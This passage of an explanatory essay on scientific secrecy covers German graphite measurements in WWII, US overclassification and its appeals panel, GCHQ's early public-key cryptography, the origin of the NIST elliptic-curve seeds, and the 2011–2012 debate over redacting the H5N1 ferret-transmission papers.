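People who argue that this secrecy worked usually cite graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project committed itself to heavy water, which it never had enough of. No published American paper contradicted them. Weart wrote that if Fermi's value had been published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". In *Piles of piles* (2020) the physicist Cameron Reed likewise blamed Bothe's error for the German decision to drop graphite.

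Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and reached a different conclusion. Bothe and Jensen built a sphere of graphite 110 cm across, put a neutron source in the middle and measured the diffusion length L, which describes how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. The absorption cross section σₐ, the effective target area that each atom presents to a neutron, then follows from

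σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²),

where N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering. The shorter the distance, the stronger the absorption. The theorist Werner Heisenberg's figures implied 61 cm, and Bothe and Jensen measured 36.

To test whether impurities were the cause, they burned some of the graphite and tested the ash. The ash absorbed about 7% of the neutrons, but it would have absorbed about 25% if impurities explained the whole difference. They concluded that the carbon itself was responsible. They missed the boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly and had partly escaped as vapor during the burning.

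| Measurement or estimate | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's estimate for carbon, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| German calculation of the most a carbon reactor could tolerate, 1940 | 7.8 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941, whole graphite | 9.2 |
| Bothe and Jensen, after subtracting the ash | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Bothe's graphite, recalculated by Park and colleagues | 7.7 |
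| Best American graphite of 1942, recalculated | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.2 |

Wilhelm Hanle, a German colleague, soon suspected the mistake. In April 1941 he reported that the graphite contained boron, possibly enough to explain the result, and that some of the boron might have vaporized during the burning. But the army sent reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly. This is an example of loss of correction, the persistence of an error under secrecy, in this case Germany's own.

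The army did learn about the boron. In its review of February 1942, it wrote that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe's figure, but that making purer carbon was "practically impossible". Germany was desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and needed it for steel. Park and colleagues therefore think the decision against graphite was a rational one, based on materials and wartime priorities. Their recalculated figure for Bothe's graphite is only just below the German limit.

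The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In the same month as Bothe's experiment, Fermi burned some graphite and found less than half the boron absorption that a manufacturer's analysis had predicted. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but the manufacturer's physicist told him this was unlikely. An unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania rescued the American project. A graphite company had come across it while trying to improve its electrodes. Even the number that Pegram asked Fermi to keep secret was probably wrong. Park and colleagues think that errors in the experiment made the commercial graphite look as good as pure carbon, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

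Historians still disagree about Germany's choice of heavy water over graphite. Popp and de Klerk argued in 2023 that the scientific case for it was not compelling. They cited 1947 letters in which Siemens said it could have made purer graphite, and a 1980 analysis that found a larger pile would have worked even with Bothe's figure. Park and colleagues answer that such a pile would have been impractically large. By 2026 Popp and de Klerk had changed their minds, as had Reed, and the three wrote in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026) that Bothe's measurement was correct and heavy water was the right choice. They add that cost probably mattered a great deal to the army, since Germany did not pay for deliveries from the only large heavy-water plant, which was in occupied Norway.

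Even the date of the army's decision to use heavy water is unclear. Popp and colleagues say the army made it in May 1940, but also that it was based on Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later. If the May date is right, Bothe's result can't have caused the decision, though it may have confirmed it.

Publishing Fermi's number would have given Bothe a good reason to suspect his sample, but Germany would still have needed cleaner coke. German scientists also read the Berkeley letter and then did no work on element 94 (plutonium), which suggests that lack of information was not the main obstacle. Withholding the measurement therefore probably made little difference to the German project, although Pegram could not have known that in 1940. The silence also hurt allied research. Members of the Paris group were committed to heavy water when they escaped to England, and the British followed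 them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

### What Georgy Flerov noticed

Withholding the papers hid their contents, but anyone who followed the journals could see that papers on fission had stopped appearing. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes fissions spontaneously, caught up on the foreign literature in 1942. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet program.

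The silence was at most one of several signals that drew Soviet attention to atomic energy, so it is easy to give Flerov's letter too much credit. In February 1941 another Soviet scientist, V.A. Maslov, had already pressed the defense commissar to put atomic energy to military use, relying on research that had mostly appeared abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Spies also reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, and Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit those reports with raising the Kremlin's interest in its own nuclear scientists.

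Still, Flerov's inference was largely right, and he needed no secret information to make it. Breit's committee could hardly have avoided giving this clue. Fission had been among the busiest subjects in physics, so a few harmless papers would not have hidden the gap, and publishing enough to hide it would have meant revealing real results.

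## Government classification: why too much is kept secret

After the war, US law gave the government the job that Gregory Breit's committee had done by mail, and the government now keeps secrets on a far larger scale. In 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, people working for it classified something about 49 million times. Overclassification means keeping information secret when disclosing it would not do enough harm to justify the secrecy. People who study the American system, including officials who run it, generally agree that overclassification is common, but nobody has measured how common.

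### How a document becomes secret

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which still applied in August 2026, sets the rules for most American government secrets. An official may classify information only under four conditions. The official must hold "original classification authority", which comes from the president or by written delegation. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, cryptology or weaknesses in important systems. And the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage.

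The expected damage determines the level of secrecy. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, counts the people who may make these decisions. The figures in the table come from ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

| Level | Damage expected from disclosure | Officials authorized up to this level |
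|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave | 694 |
| Secret | Serious | 963 |
| Confidential | Some | 4 |

Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and to choose the lower level if they hesitate between two. But the harm test covers only the misuse averted (B), not the value lost (D), so officials don't have to consider what scientists, voters or other agencies could have done with the information.

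When officials classify information, they are supposed to set a date or event that will end the secrecy. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, with exceptions for human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Agencies can get permission to keep some kinds of information secret past 25, 50 or 75 years.

Most classified documents never go through the harm test. Anyone with a security clearance who copies, summarizes or quotes classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. This is called derivative classification. If the sources have different declassification dates, the new document gets the latest one. In 2017 there were 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, or about 840 to one.

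People who classify derivatively often work from a guide that lists what is secret and why. ISOO examined nine such guides in fiscal 2024 and found eight deficient. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. An error in a guide will recur in every document that relies on it, so thousands of employees can make the same mistake even if they are careful.

### Born secret

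Nuclear weapons information follows a different rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or on making the nuclear material for them, are "restricted data" unless the government has removed them from that category. No official has to classify this information, so people call it "born secret". The government has also interpreted the act as covering ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, which an executive order could not restrict. Restricted data also have no automatic declassification date.

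The rule has had one serious test in court. In 1979 the government sued to stop the *Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The author had no clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article. About six months later a newspaper published a similar account, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so it is still unclear whether the government can use the act against people who never had access to its secrets. Mark and Scher, who consider the act a precedent for classifying AI research, call such a ban a classic prior restraint. Courts presume these bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

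In the act's favor, Mark and Scher point out that there has been no widely publicized report of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon. But they concede that a bomb takes infrastructure as well as knowledge, which makes it hard to say how much of this record is due to secrecy.

### What the evidence of overclassification is worth

In 1997 a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government kept far too much secret. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, the commission found a culture of secrecy so entrenched that it urged Congress to pass a law allowing classification only when the need could be demonstrated. Congress largely ignored the recommendation. The commission had two years and good access, but it relied mainly on testimony and existing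 records and did not use a representative sample of documents to estimate how often they were classified unnecessarily.

The numbers people quote for overclassification are mostly officials' guesses. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought that only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. At a House hearing in 2004, a Pentagon security official, Carol Haave, settled on about half after a congressman pressed her for a figure. ISOO's director at the time, William Leonard, guessed somewhat more than half, but he included information that met the criteria for classification and that he thought officials should have chosen to release anyway. All four knew the system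 well and thought the problem was large, but they were estimating different things, and none had taken a sample.

The Information Security Oversight Office samples classified documents, but mostly to check the paperwork. In fiscal 2024 its inspectors read 161 documents at five agencies and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which has little bearing on whether the contents should have been secret. Four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that came from other agencies, so they were hardly typical.

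In 2006, the Information Security Oversight Office audited records that agencies had withdrawn from the open shelves of the National Archives because they considered them still classified. It examined 1,353 of these records and judged that 24% clearly failed the standard for classification and another 12% were questionable. This is an actual error rate, but for an unusual group of old papers that researchers had already been free to read.

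It is also hard to tell whether classification is rising or falling. ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* counted 351,150 original decisions and 15.3 million derivative ones. By 2016 original decisions had fallen to 39,240, the lowest on record, though the Federation of American Scientists (2017) warned against reading much into the figure. Original decisions rose by half the next year. Derivative decisions more than tripled between 2004 and 2017, partly because agencies began to count more electronic documents. In 2024 inspectors visited an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents and found that most were replies to emails or forwarded messages. ISOO has published no government-wide count since 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor.

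Cost figures are also unreliable. The National Archives put the annual cost of classification at over $18.39 billion in its announcement of ISOO's 2017 report. But agencies' reported spending on clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the spending had changed or only the accounting.

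### The appeals panel

The best systematic evidence of overclassification comes from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses or takes too long to answer, the requester can appeal to the panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the National Security Council and the office of the director of national intelligence. The CIA also gets a vote on its own information. The review is only partly independent, because many members work for agencies that classify information. But the panel decides by majority, so no agency can veto the release of its own secrets, although its head can appeal to the president.

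The overall totals and the figures for 2018 and 2019 are from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). The 2017 figures are from *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, which is a private group that campaigns for the release of government records. The rest are from ISOO's report on the panel's early years and its report for 2024.

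| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Secrecy upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996–September 1999 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| Fiscal 2017 | (50 appeals) | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| All, 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |

Over its first 23 years, the panel released more than the agency wanted to for three-quarters of the documents. The appealed documents are not a random sample, because requesters pick documents they care about and appeals they think they can win, so the same share may not apply to all classified documents. Three frequent requesters received decisions on 412 documents between 2015 and 2019, and the panel released at least part of 363 of them (88%). The mix of cases also changes from year to year, which may be why the share the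 panel upheld rose from 7% to 47% in two years.

Selection also works in the other direction, because agencies release most of what people request before the panel sees it. In fiscal 2004, they reviewed about 304,000 pages on request and released 74% in full and 21% in part. The panel gets the material agencies were most determined to keep secret, and it still overrules them more than half the time.

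Many of the documents are decades old, so a release may show only that the agency kept the secret too long, not that it was wrong to classify the document originally. For example, one set the panel released in full in fiscal 2024 dealt with American involvement in Laos in 1961.

Few people get this far. The panel decided 14 appeals in fiscal 2024 and had about 1,200 waiting. At that pace, clearing the queue would take about 85 years. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), more than half of the cases reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. Rules that ISOO (2026) issued in August allow the panel to send such cases back, which gives an agency that left a request unanswered for a year another year to answer it.

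A more promising change now requires agencies to write the panel's rulings into their guides, and the panel's staff will check that they have. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) had complained that the panel's good example had not appreciably changed what some agencies did. If agencies comply, a single ruling could correct thousands of derivative decisions.

### Why officials lean toward secrecy

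Officials who release something harmful may lose a clearance, a job or, in serious cases, their freedom, while those who classify something needlessly will probably never hear about it. The executive order provides for sanctions against people who fail to classify properly, but excessive secrecy carries no criminal penalty. The Knight Institute still recommends that Congress adopt financial penalties for senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify.

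A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that releasing a document would do harm, R the personal cost to the official of releasing it wrongly, and S the personal cost of keeping it secret needlessly. Someone who cares only about those costs will classify when pR is greater than (1 − p)S, that is, when

p > S / (R + S).

Suppose a wrongful release is 100 times as bad for the official as needless secrecy (an invented ratio). The official will then classify any document with more than about a 1% chance of causing harm if released. If a wrongful release is only four times as bad as needless secrecy for the country as a whole, the threshold should be 20%, and the official will wrongly classify every document with a chance of harm between 1% and 20%. This happens even if the official is honest and judges the danger correctly. Most officials presumably also care about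 the public, which would raise their threshold, but the difference in incentives helps explain why the instruction to leave doubtful cases unclassified has so little effect.

The order also directs people with access to secrets to challenge any classification they think is wrong, and forbids retaliation against them. In fiscal 2024 the appeals panel received one such challenge, from someone with access to National Security Agency (NSA) information, and ruled for the agency. Other challenges may have ended inside the agencies. Still, one is a small number for a system that, at the last count, made tens of millions of classification decisions a year.

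Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. The order forbids classifying anything to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, but the person who applies this rule may be the one with something to hide. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men obtained the report, which had been declassified. It described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. But a federal appeals court declined in 2005 to call the refusal a fraud, partly because details about the bomber itself might have been sensitive at the time.

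### The case for caution

The 2005 ruling touches on the main argument for classifying information that looks harmless, which is that an adversary may piece it together. The *Progressive*'s writer said he had worked out the hydrogen bomb this way, and Georgy Flerov had inferred an atomic bomb program from a gap in the journals. A reviewer who sees one document at a time can't know what a foreign intelligence service already has, and a historian who requests the document knows even less.

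This argument is sound but has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could reveal something harmful when combined with others. The executive order allows a narrower version. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the harm test, and the separate items can stay public.

The other defense is that a wrongful release is permanent. An agency may reclassify a released document only if it can get the information back without drawing undue attention, which is seldom possible once something is online. Some of what looks like overclassification is therefore probably justified because it helps avoid rare disasters. But, as with other dangerous findings, permanence is a better reason to be cautious at first than to keep something secret for 40 years. Excessive secrecy may also weaken the protection of real secrets. ISOO's director,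 Michael Thomas, told the president in 2025 that overclassification and other long-standing faults in the system erode public trust and endanger national security.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

An unusually clear case of a scientific finding kept secret too long comes from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was expensive and risky to deliver. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle, because the recipient could publish instructions for encrypting messages that only the recipient could decrypt.

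Ellis had no practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. The sender turns a message m, written as a number, into

c = mⁿ mod n,

the remainder after dividing mⁿ by n. Anyone who knows p and q can reverse this step, and as far as anyone knew, nobody else could do so in a reasonable time if the primes were large enough. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

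GCHQ neither published these results nor made much use of them at the time. Computers were slow, and the staff had no proof that the methods were safe. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and the same key exchange that Williamson had found. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a more general form of Cocks's method, now known as RSA. Outsiders built it into web browsers, bank systems and software updates. They also invented digital signatures, which GCHQ had missed. Their decades of attempts to break RSA gave people better grounds for trusting it than any internal review could have. GCHQ disclosed that it had made the discoveries first only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

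The three findings stayed unique for about six, four and two years, which suggests a rediscovery rate of roughly 0.25 a year. This is a very rough estimate from three linked events in a fast-growing field. At that rate, though, a finding would have had about a 0.1% chance of staying unique for the full 27 years.

The early secrecy may have helped GCHQ, since a few more years without strong civilian encryption presumably made it easier to read other people's messages, which was part of its job. The public may not have lost much, because computers were slow. After 1977 it is hard to see what silence about the method protected, except perhaps an impression of how much the agency knew. No outsider was in a position to ask why GCHQ kept the secret for another 20 years.

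### The elliptic-curve seeds

In the second cryptographic case, the missing information turned out to have always been harmless, and its absence caused the damage. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each has the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime. According to Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, certificates based on these curves secure much of the web.

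Some values of b could in theory give a curve with a hidden weakness. To show that nobody had picked b by hand, the designers put an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is impractical to reverse. They then derived b from the output. Anyone could check that b came from the seed, but not where the seed came from, so someone who knew of a secret weakness could have tried seeds until one gave a weak curve.

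The NSA had supplied the seeds with no explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, which was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither Solinas nor the colleague who wrote the code could remember the details, and a search for archives failed. Suspicion of the agency was reasonable, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, 2026).

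Most specialists trusted the curves anyway. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that outsiders had missed for more than 15 years. Two years later Daniel Bernstein, who had designed a competing curve, and Tanja Lange described how the agency could have exploited its freedom to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. In 2023 Valsorda offered a $12,288 reward for the origin of the seeds, tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

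In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers claimed the bounty on the NIST elliptic curve seeds with an answer that their AI model Claude had found. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the program. For P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, the generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the 1,842nd number it tried became the seed.

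This leaves little room for a backdoor. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds. Even if the NSA could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had only about 2³⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times fewer than Bernstein and Lange assumed for their technique. Valsorda could not find a good explanation for why about half of the seeds that look valid never appeared in the standard, but his figure of 16 curves per second more than allows for this.

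The NSA would have lost nothing by writing "we used the clock" in 1997. Because it didn't, even insiders misremembered the origin, and people who tried to solve the puzzle spent years hashing jokes. This is a mild form of loss of correction. Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography, and Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, likewise says such doubt erodes trust in basic infrastructure. (Robinson's employer, the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, received the reward.) Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's, though he adds that signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are about to replace them.

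## The H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011–2012

Most research on dangerous viruses is unclassified, and the scientists who do it expect to publish. In December 2011 a US advisory board took the unusual step of asking two journals to cut the details from papers on bird flu. A little over three months later it reversed its advice. The votes, the reasons on each side and a leaked complaint from one member are all public, so outsiders can follow this decision more closely than most.

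### Two experiments on ferrets

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that doctors first found in people in 1997. By early 2012, about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. Most of those infected had caught it from birds, because the virus hardly ever passed between people. Virologists feared that it might evolve to spread easily among people, but nobody knew whether it could.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo each altered H5N1 until it spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists use ferrets as a stand-in for people because flu affects both in some similar ways. Kawaoka's group used a hybrid of H5N1 and a less virulent flu virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded both groups.

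This was gain-of-function research, though the term is loose. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that biologists use it for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, dangerous or not, and that this ambiguity confused American policy for a decade. The case for the two studies was that laboratories monitoring wild birds would learn which changes to look for, and governments would know that the threat was real. The case against them was that someone might make the virus deliberately or it might escape from a laboratory.

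Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security review, so redaction could then protect only the details. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid", the result "very bad news", and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

### A review at the last minute

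The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on legitimate research that someone could misuse. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists up to 25 voting members, with backgrounds from microbiology and public health to law enforcement and scientific publishing, plus non-voting representatives of 15 federal agencies. The board had no legal authority to block or change an article.

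The board provided outside review, since its members had not done the experiments and did not work for Fouchier or Kawaoka. But it was less independent of the government, because NIH, which had paid for both studies, also planned the board's meetings and chose the speakers.

In 2007 the board proposed a system for reviewing dual-use research. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the proposal was still waiting for an official response when the bird flu papers arrived in late 2011. So no general American policy had required anyone to weigh the danger of these experiments before NIH funded them. The journals and their peer reviewers recognized the problem only after Fouchier had sent his manuscript to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that the government then asked the board for advice, and that the board examined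 the papers in October. By then the viruses existed and editors and reviewers had read the methods, so the board could do little except recommend what the articles should contain.

### December 2011: publish the conclusion, cut the methods

The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the papers to explain the purpose of the work and the safety measures. The health department agreed and asked the researchers and journals to make these changes. The department's statement is reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

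The vote was unanimous, and 22 members of the board explained it in *Science* in January. They had found the risk of public harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. They feared a pandemic worse than the one in 1918, and wrote that one of the altered viruses had stayed highly lethal while gaining the ability to spread. In their view, the public would get most of the benefit from knowing the basic result. They compared their position to the one nuclear physicists faced in the 1940s, and said that such choices should not be left to small segments of government, science or society.

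The board was mainly concerned about misuse. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board also worried about accidents if other laboratories repeated the work, but that this concern was secondary at first.

Withholding the details from everyone would have defeated much of the purpose of the research, so the plan relied on the government's promise to develop a secure way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them. Fouchier doubted that this could work. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), a computer security researcher's blog post, quotes an interview in which he said he had listed well over 100 organizations and probably 1,000 experts who should see the details. He expected anything shared with more than ten people to get out.

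His point about numbers is easy to check. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the details in a year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

with 1,000 recipients, but only about 1% with ten. Fouchier exaggerated how quickly a secret escapes, but a list of 1,000 people is still very hard to protect. The blog's author had tried a smaller version. Some 20 years earlier he had discovered an attack on the internet's address system and shown the paper only to trusted colleagues and a security response center. Attackers eventually used the method anyway, through a leak, a theft or rediscovery. He concluded that he had been wrong to hold the paper back, because the delay had mainly hindered the development of defenses.

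On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it. The pause lasted a year. The journals also agreed to delay publishing the papers.

### The Geneva meeting

The World Health Organization had a particular reason to worry about redaction. Laboratories abroad depend on countries with H5N1 outbreaks for samples, and in 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's members had agreed that the countries providing viruses should share in the benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka had received their samples through WHO's network. If the United States kept the results from the countries most at risk, those countries might become less willing to send samples.

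On February 16 and 17, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers and heard from the researchers. They agreed that redaction was not workable for these papers. The researchers had used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. And nobody had a practical way to get the details to scattered laboratories while keeping them confidential. The participants thought a system for doing so might be useful for other findings, but it would first need international agreement on who could have access, who would run it and who would be liable.

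*One Study, Two Paths* reports that scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. That is broadly right. They preferred full disclosure "from a public health perspective", but first wanted the research explained to the public and its safety reviewed. They also wanted the pause on experiments to continue.

The meeting has less authority on whether publication was worth the risk because of who took part. According to its report, WHO invited people directly involved in the research, its oversight or its possible publication, along with representatives of affected countries. Many of them therefore had a stake in the outcome, and the agenda left out the wider social and scientific questions. The meeting's conclusion about managed access is more convincing, because American officials had promised to set up a system and also failed to find a way to do it.

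### The board changes its advice

The health department called the board back for a closed meeting on March 29 and 30. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their manuscripts to clarify their results, and the members questioned them in person. The board also received unpublished data on how the virus was behaving in the wild and a classified briefing on security.

The most important clarification was about how lethal the altered viruses were. In January members had written that one of the viruses remained highly lethal. In March the majority concluded that neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as lethal as its parent strain. The experiments could not easily settle this disagreement because, according to the WHO report, neither group had designed its study to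 measure how lethal the viruses were or how well they spread.

Scientists were also arguing about how often ordinary H5N1 kills people. *H5N1*, an online timeline of the controversy, records that the virologist Peter Palese argued in February that WHO's fatality rate was much too high. The rate counts deaths among confirmed cases, so it overstates the danger if many people have mild, untested infections. To use invented numbers, if 60 of 100 confirmed patients died but another 900 people had undetected mild infections, the true rate would be 6% instead of 60%. Even 6% would be disastrous in a virus that spread like ordinary flu, so this dispute alone was not a strong reason to publish.

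The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarification. The majority thought neither paper would allow anyone to do serious harm in the near future. It also concluded from new evidence from the field that knowing the specific changes could improve surveillance and help with decisions about vaccines, and it worried that redaction would damage international cooperation. But it supported publishing Fouchier's paper only if he added nothing that would help someone make a virus both lethal and transmissible.

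The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so watching for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. The dissenters also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

On April 20, NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

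### Was the March meeting one-sided?

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the six dissenters, wrote to NIH in April that officials had planned the meeting in a way that would produce the result they got. Someone leaked the letter. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarizes it, and CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) covers the reply by Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy. (Osterholm's own research center publishes CIDRAP News, but both articles report the two positions in detail.)

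| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The agenda gave a one-sided picture of risks and benefits | The aim was a rigorous discussion; members got a draft agenda eight days ahead, and NIH found no comments from Osterholm |
| The experts on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves | Board members are impartial experts and discussed this question at length |
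| Nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance and control spoke | A US agriculture official and a senior WHO official represented that field |
| Important senior flu experts were missing, despite his efforts | NIH received no suggested names from him |
| The classified briefing was incomplete, even "useless", and ignored rogue or careless scientists | Several agencies took part, and many members found it helpful |
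| The meeting put off the larger policy problem | The board's task was to judge two revised papers, while work on the larger problem continued separately |

Patterson's point about the agenda is fair. Osterholm could have objected before the meeting, and he presented some of the missing arguments himself, including the risk of an accident. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes his belief that the H1N1 flu that returned in 1977, after a 20-year absence, had leaked from a Russian laboratory working on a vaccine.

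Her reply about expertise is weaker. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Fouchier's paper would help someone without great skill or resources to make the virus. The specialists best able to answer that question had a stake in the board's advice, which could affect their own publications. The board's general expertise could not replace the judgment of a specialist with no stake in the outcome. Osterholm also had a reasonable point about surveillance. Experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change practice in affected countries without major new resources. A senior WHO official might not have known what a poorly funded veterinary laboratory could do with the data.

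Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against the Fouchier paper, thought Osterholm's points were valid and deserved serious discussion. Osterholm thought officials were more interested in getting the government out of a difficult position than in a careful analysis, though he did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive. He also warned that the difficulty would return, because Fouchier had told the board about another result that was not in the manuscript.

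### Explaining the reversal

The board's deliberations were closed, so there is no direct evidence that members suppressed doubts before the December vote. The vote did have some features associated with groupthink, since the board was deliberating confidentially about a frightening threat and was unanimous on a question that divided other scientists. But inferring groupthink from the later reversal would repeat Janis's mistake of starting with a bad outcome and looking for a bad process.

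Shared evidence explains the unanimity at least as well. Every member had the same two manuscripts, which did not make clear how lethal the altered viruses were, and had probably heard Fouchier's alarming description. The problem also resembled a hidden profile, except that some of the people with the missing facts were not in the room. The researchers could have clarified what had happened to their ferrets, and officials at other agencies could have said whether anyone was able to run a managed access system.

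The board was probably under some pressure in March to vote for publication. The government had promised a system for passing on the redacted details but could not deliver it, and a vote to publish would remove the need for one. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that officials "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. In its published findings, the board mentioned the need for such a system but did not give its absence as a reason for publishing these papers. Anyone who read only the findings would conclude that the board had changed its mind because the papers were safer and more useful than it had thought.

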